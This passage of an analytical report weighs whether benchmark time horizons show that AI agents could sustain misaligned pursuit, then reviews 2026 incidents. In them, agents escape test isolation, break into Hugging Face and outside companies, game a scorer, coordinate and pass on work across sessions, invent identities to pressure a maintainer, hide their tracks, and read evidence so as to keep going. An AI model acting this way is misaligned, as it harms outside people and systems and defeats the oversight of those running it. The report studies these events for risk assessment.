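One answer is that horizons overstate what a misaligned agent could do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that benchmarks reward what is easy to measure, so a model can pass a bar exam without being able to do much of a lawyer's job. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power to affect the world, which depends on what people let it do. They expect that a system will have to prove itself where mistakes matter less before anyone gives it control over something important, and an erratic system would fail there.

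This argument is strong when applied to time horizons. Agents do worse when they work inside companies, when instructions are incomplete and when people judge the result. Misaligned pursuit would also add opponents and remove help. Each of these differences suggests shorter time horizons than benchmarks measure. METR treats benchmark results as an upper bound for much the same reason.

But the argument holds only if whatever makes agents fail at paid work would also make them fail at misaligned pursuit. This is doubtful for some of the gap between benchmarks and real work. A maintainer may reject badly documented code, for example, but that doesn't stop an agent that doesn't need the maintainer's approval. The argument also requires that people withhold access until a system is reliable. OpenAI's researchers already run several agents each, on tasks that the agents finish alone less than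 half the time. People seem willing to delegate a lot to an unreliable system when they expect to catch its mistakes.

The opposite answer is that time horizons understate the danger. An employer needs a particular job done to a particular standard, usually on the first or second attempt. A misaligned agent may need to succeed only once, at a task and time it chooses, and may do serious harm without finishing. It can also use methods that METR would score as cheating. On this view, requiring a 50% success rate is far too strict, and the best agents' success on week-long software projects is a better guide to the upper end of their ability than their average across a varied suite of tasks.

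This argument is most convincing when a failed attempt does little to hurt the agent's later chances. Operators must often miss failed attempts or not respond to them, and new attempts must differ enough from the old ones to have a fresh chance of success. The agent must also recognise good opportunities and continue without prompting, although METR's software had to keep prompting agents to continue in the speedrun. The harmful task has to resemble the clean, checkable work that agents do well. If it requires months of judgement under pressure, the week-long software projects are weak evidence that agents could do it.

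Lewis gives reasons for a third answer, that horizons can't be converted into real ability because the scale has no fixed unit. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, an extra hour of time horizon doesn't always represent the same increase in ability. Lewis notes that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If each minute represented the same amount of capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

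Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids that absurdity but still doesn't give the scale a natural unit. Lewis finds that the logarithm closely follows the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, with each additional 6 percentage points worth about one doubling of the horizon. He suggests that the exponential growth comes partly from how much longer people take as tasks get harder for them. A child who hasn't memorised the multiplication tables may take many times longer than an adult to work out an answer, yet few people would call the adult many times as capable. The length of a task also depends on who does it, as the difference between insiders' and newcomers' times showed.

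If Lewis is right, it makes no sense to say that a model with a 12-hour horizon is halfway to one that can run a dangerous project, or to divide the horizon by some factor to allow for real conditions. The corrections for context and human review earlier in this report would convert between results on particular sets of tasks, but would not measure how much coherence an agent has.

But horizons can still be useful for judging risk if Lewis is right. He accepts that scores can usually put models in order, and a threshold needs only an order and a reference point. METR's 20-hour judgement requires that the threats are harder than the 20-hour tasks, and that a model which does better on the suite would also do better at the threats. It doesn't require every hour to represent the same gain. Ruling out any conversion would mean assuming that no such reference point can be found, or that the order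 breaks down outside the suite. The order may well break down in places, as it did when the models that scored best with full instructions scored worst with incomplete ones.

Lewis advises breaking broad questions into specific ones and answering each with its own evidence. For misaligned pursuit, evaluators could measure how often an agent recovers after someone undoes its work, how accurately it predicts which tasks it can finish, and whether it returns to an abandoned goal in a new session. METR takes a step in this direction by distinguishing between starting a rogue deployment and making one robust.

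## What have agents done in real systems without being asked?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each reported that agents had acted against real companies or people during cybersecurity tests. These episodes show what agents did on live systems that no benchmark had described and where people could resist, although they were not designed to measure coherence. In all three cases the testers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

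### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began running at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI had controls meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

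Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

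METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), described them as looking for answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and concluded from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They spent the following days looking for a way to fool that check, and hoped to learn how it worked from Hugging Face's private data.

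METR had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 agents cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited getting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30. These figures are rough because METR did not check the labels closely and the two categories overlap.

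Hundreds of agents kept to a shared aim for days, but they spent much of that time trying to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI had not set up the scorer to read transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. The agents could not easily discover their mistake, because submitting ended an agent's run. They found a way for a finished run to send some information back to the board, but by 13 July they had learned little more than part of the command that started the scorer.

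The first agent to use the main board posted a request for help late on 8 July. On 10 July another agent found working Hugging Face credentials, and early the next morning the agents began extracting data from the company's servers. About 21 hours later, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The effort against the company lasted about three days, and the activity METR examined on the board lasted about five.

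### How the effort outlived single agents

The project continued partly because, about ten hours after the board began, the agent that started it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent divided the work into several lines of research and gave out hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newer agent.

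Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others in their group, and several apparently crashed their runs this way. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

These handovers show that agents can pass on knowledge and unfinished work when their runs end. But the agents didn't have to pass on a goal in their notes, because OpenAI had given them all the same kind of task, and each new agent was already trying to satisfy the same scorer. An agent with an unusual goal of its own would have to persuade its successors to adopt it.

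On 6 July, after an outage exposed a security problem, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the software the agents had been misusing, which erased an unauthorised message board. Two days later, new agents that had never seen the board were communicating in much the same way. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the start of this behaviour to May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. Similar models in similar circumstances can evidently arrive at the same plan without remembering it, so erasing an agent's memory may not end the behaviour.

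The agents were much weaker at judging their own progress. They repeatedly saw patterns in random system failures and made confident predictions that turned out wrong. Some overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object before taking a risky step. By 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them, and none tried to alert a human. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents did occasionally hold back. When one asked the board for permission to email a researcher for access to data, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

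The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. So the counts of messages and participants are much firmer evidence than the descriptions of strategy.

### An attempt to pressure a software maintainer

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cyber challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total outside the scope of the test.

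Most of these actions came from one sustained effort by an agent running Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. To solve its challenge, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

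The unsanctioned activity across all ten runs took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security staff then noticed unusual traffic and ended every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence that the activity caused harm, but it thinks that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

This episode comes closer to the conditions of misaligned pursuit than the attack on Hugging Face in one respect, because the agent changed its approach when a maintainer resisted. But it failed to persuade the maintainer. One refusal doesn't show that agents are generally bad at persuasion, and a less careful maintainer might have approved the code.

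AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own set-up. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its scope to solve the challenge, but other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to contact outsiders. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

In one case, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in later, separate runs found and used them. As in the OpenAI case, these agents already had the same assignment.

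### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an error in another company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. A later search found a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access.

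Anthropic counts seven runs across the four incidents, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Every agent worked alone and was trying to retrieve the flag it had been assigned. The outcomes varied a great deal:

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, copied user data and deleted records |
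| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

The Mythos 5 run is the best evidence of persistence by a single agent. The agent needed to register an account, and when its first attempts failed, it tried other ways until one worked. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which Anthropic at first took as a sign of an honest mistake.

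Anthropic later changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and added clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. An agent that is strongly inclined to finish its task can therefore keep going even when the evidence suggests it should stop.

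The internal model's decision to stop is less reassuring because the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns from the same transcript.

After a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an agent named MJ Rathbun, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind (Anthropic, 2026). This shows that an agent can respond to a refusal with hostility in ordinary use, but a single article is little evidence of long-term coherence.

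### Two readings of the incidents

These agents did several things that METR's suite hardly tests. They navigated live systems that nobody had prepared for them, and they obtained credentials, internet access and accounts that their tasks had not supplied. When one route failed, they tried another. The AISI agent adapted to opposition from a person, and the OpenAI agents continued a project after some of the original participants had gone. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that agents lose coherence as soon as they leave a clean benchmark.

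The OpenAI agents also departed somewhat from their assignment, which was to exploit a specified weakness. They were pursuing a passing score, and some gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. OpenAI intended neither aim, so this fits the definition of misaligned pursuit.

In all three test incidents, however, the agents' aims grew out of their assigned tasks. The AISI agent was trying to solve its challenge, Anthropic found that its models never pursued anything beyond their assigned exercises, and the passing score was a measure OpenAI had built into the test. The agents used forbidden methods to pursue the goals they were given, or sometimes distorted versions of those goals. These cases provide no evidence that an agent formed a goal unrelated to its work and protected it across many different assignments.

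The work also suited agents unusually well. An attempt to break into a system usually succeeds or fails at once, so the agent knows what to try next. The Hugging Face attack accelerated within hours of the first successful access. In contrast, the agents had almost no feedback on how the scorer graded them, and they held a false belief about it for days. Similarly, agents do best on benchmarks when they can easily check their work.

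The agents worked in parallel, and nobody had to keep the project on course for longer than a few days. If all 700 had worked throughout the 21 hours before the mass shutdown, they would have put in nearly 15,000 hours in total, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic's cases show sustained activity for 10 to 34 hours, measured in agent time rather than human time.

People stopped these agents, but that is only partly reassuring. The maintainer refused the malicious code, AISI shut down its runs and Hugging Face cut off access. However, most of the coordinators at OpenAI had already stopped for a reason METR couldn't identify, and Anthropic discovered the January incident months later, while collecting transcripts for METR. A longer episode that nobody noticed might have ended differently.

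On balance, the incidents are good evidence that some agents can sustain technical work for a day or more in unfamiliar real systems. They are much weaker evidence about projects that take months, require other people's trust or serve a goal that no one assigned.

### What the incidents can say about frequency

An incident shows that something can happen, but not how often. The public record includes cases that someone noticed, considered serious and chose to disclose. It leaves out most runs in which an agent gave up or behaved well, so a collection of incidents makes agents look more persistent than they usually are. It also leaves out anything agents did without being caught, which could make them look worse at avoiding detection than they are. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants them to log incidents systematically.

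Calculating a rate also requires a count of the runs in which nothing happened. AISI provides that count, which gives a rate of 10 in 122 runs, or 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent, but they weren't fully independent because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

The average also hides large differences between models. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Both of Sol's unsanctioned actions occurred in one run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. The table compares these rates with two other sources of evidence from Anthropic.

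| What the figure covers | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Anthropic, runs in the three incidents from its first search | 6 of about 141,000 | 0.004% |
| Anthropic, simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 | – | About 80% |
| Anthropic, the same simulation, two newer models | – | About 30% |

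These rates differ so much because they measure different things. Anthropic's first search covered cyber tests in which it thought the model might have reached the internet, and counted only serious breaches of outside systems. Its simulation put models in a situation much like one that had already gone wrong, with no permitted solution. AISI's runs fall between these extremes, and AISI counted any distinct action outside the test's scope.

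Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe. Because this search didn't depend on an alarm being raised, it gives some idea of what the public record might have missed. But Anthropic also found that the Mythos 5 transcript would have fooled one of its new monitors, because the model's claims about being in a simulation were persuasive. Claude could have made the same mistake when reviewing the transcripts.

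AISI's 8% is the share of runs with at least one stray action, so it isn't a rate of coherent misaligned pursuit. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. If no other run involved a comparable effort, the rate of such pursuit was 1 in 122, or 0.8%, and about 2% for Mythos 5 alone. The 8% also includes failed attempts, among them the most serious ones. It doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, where filters are normally on and most tasks have nothing to do with hacking.

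Multiplying any of these rates by the number of agents in use would be misleading, because agents can influence each other. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's unauthorised board, which would be 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 2.4% if it launched 50,000. But an agent's chance of joining the attack depended heavily on whether it had found the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.
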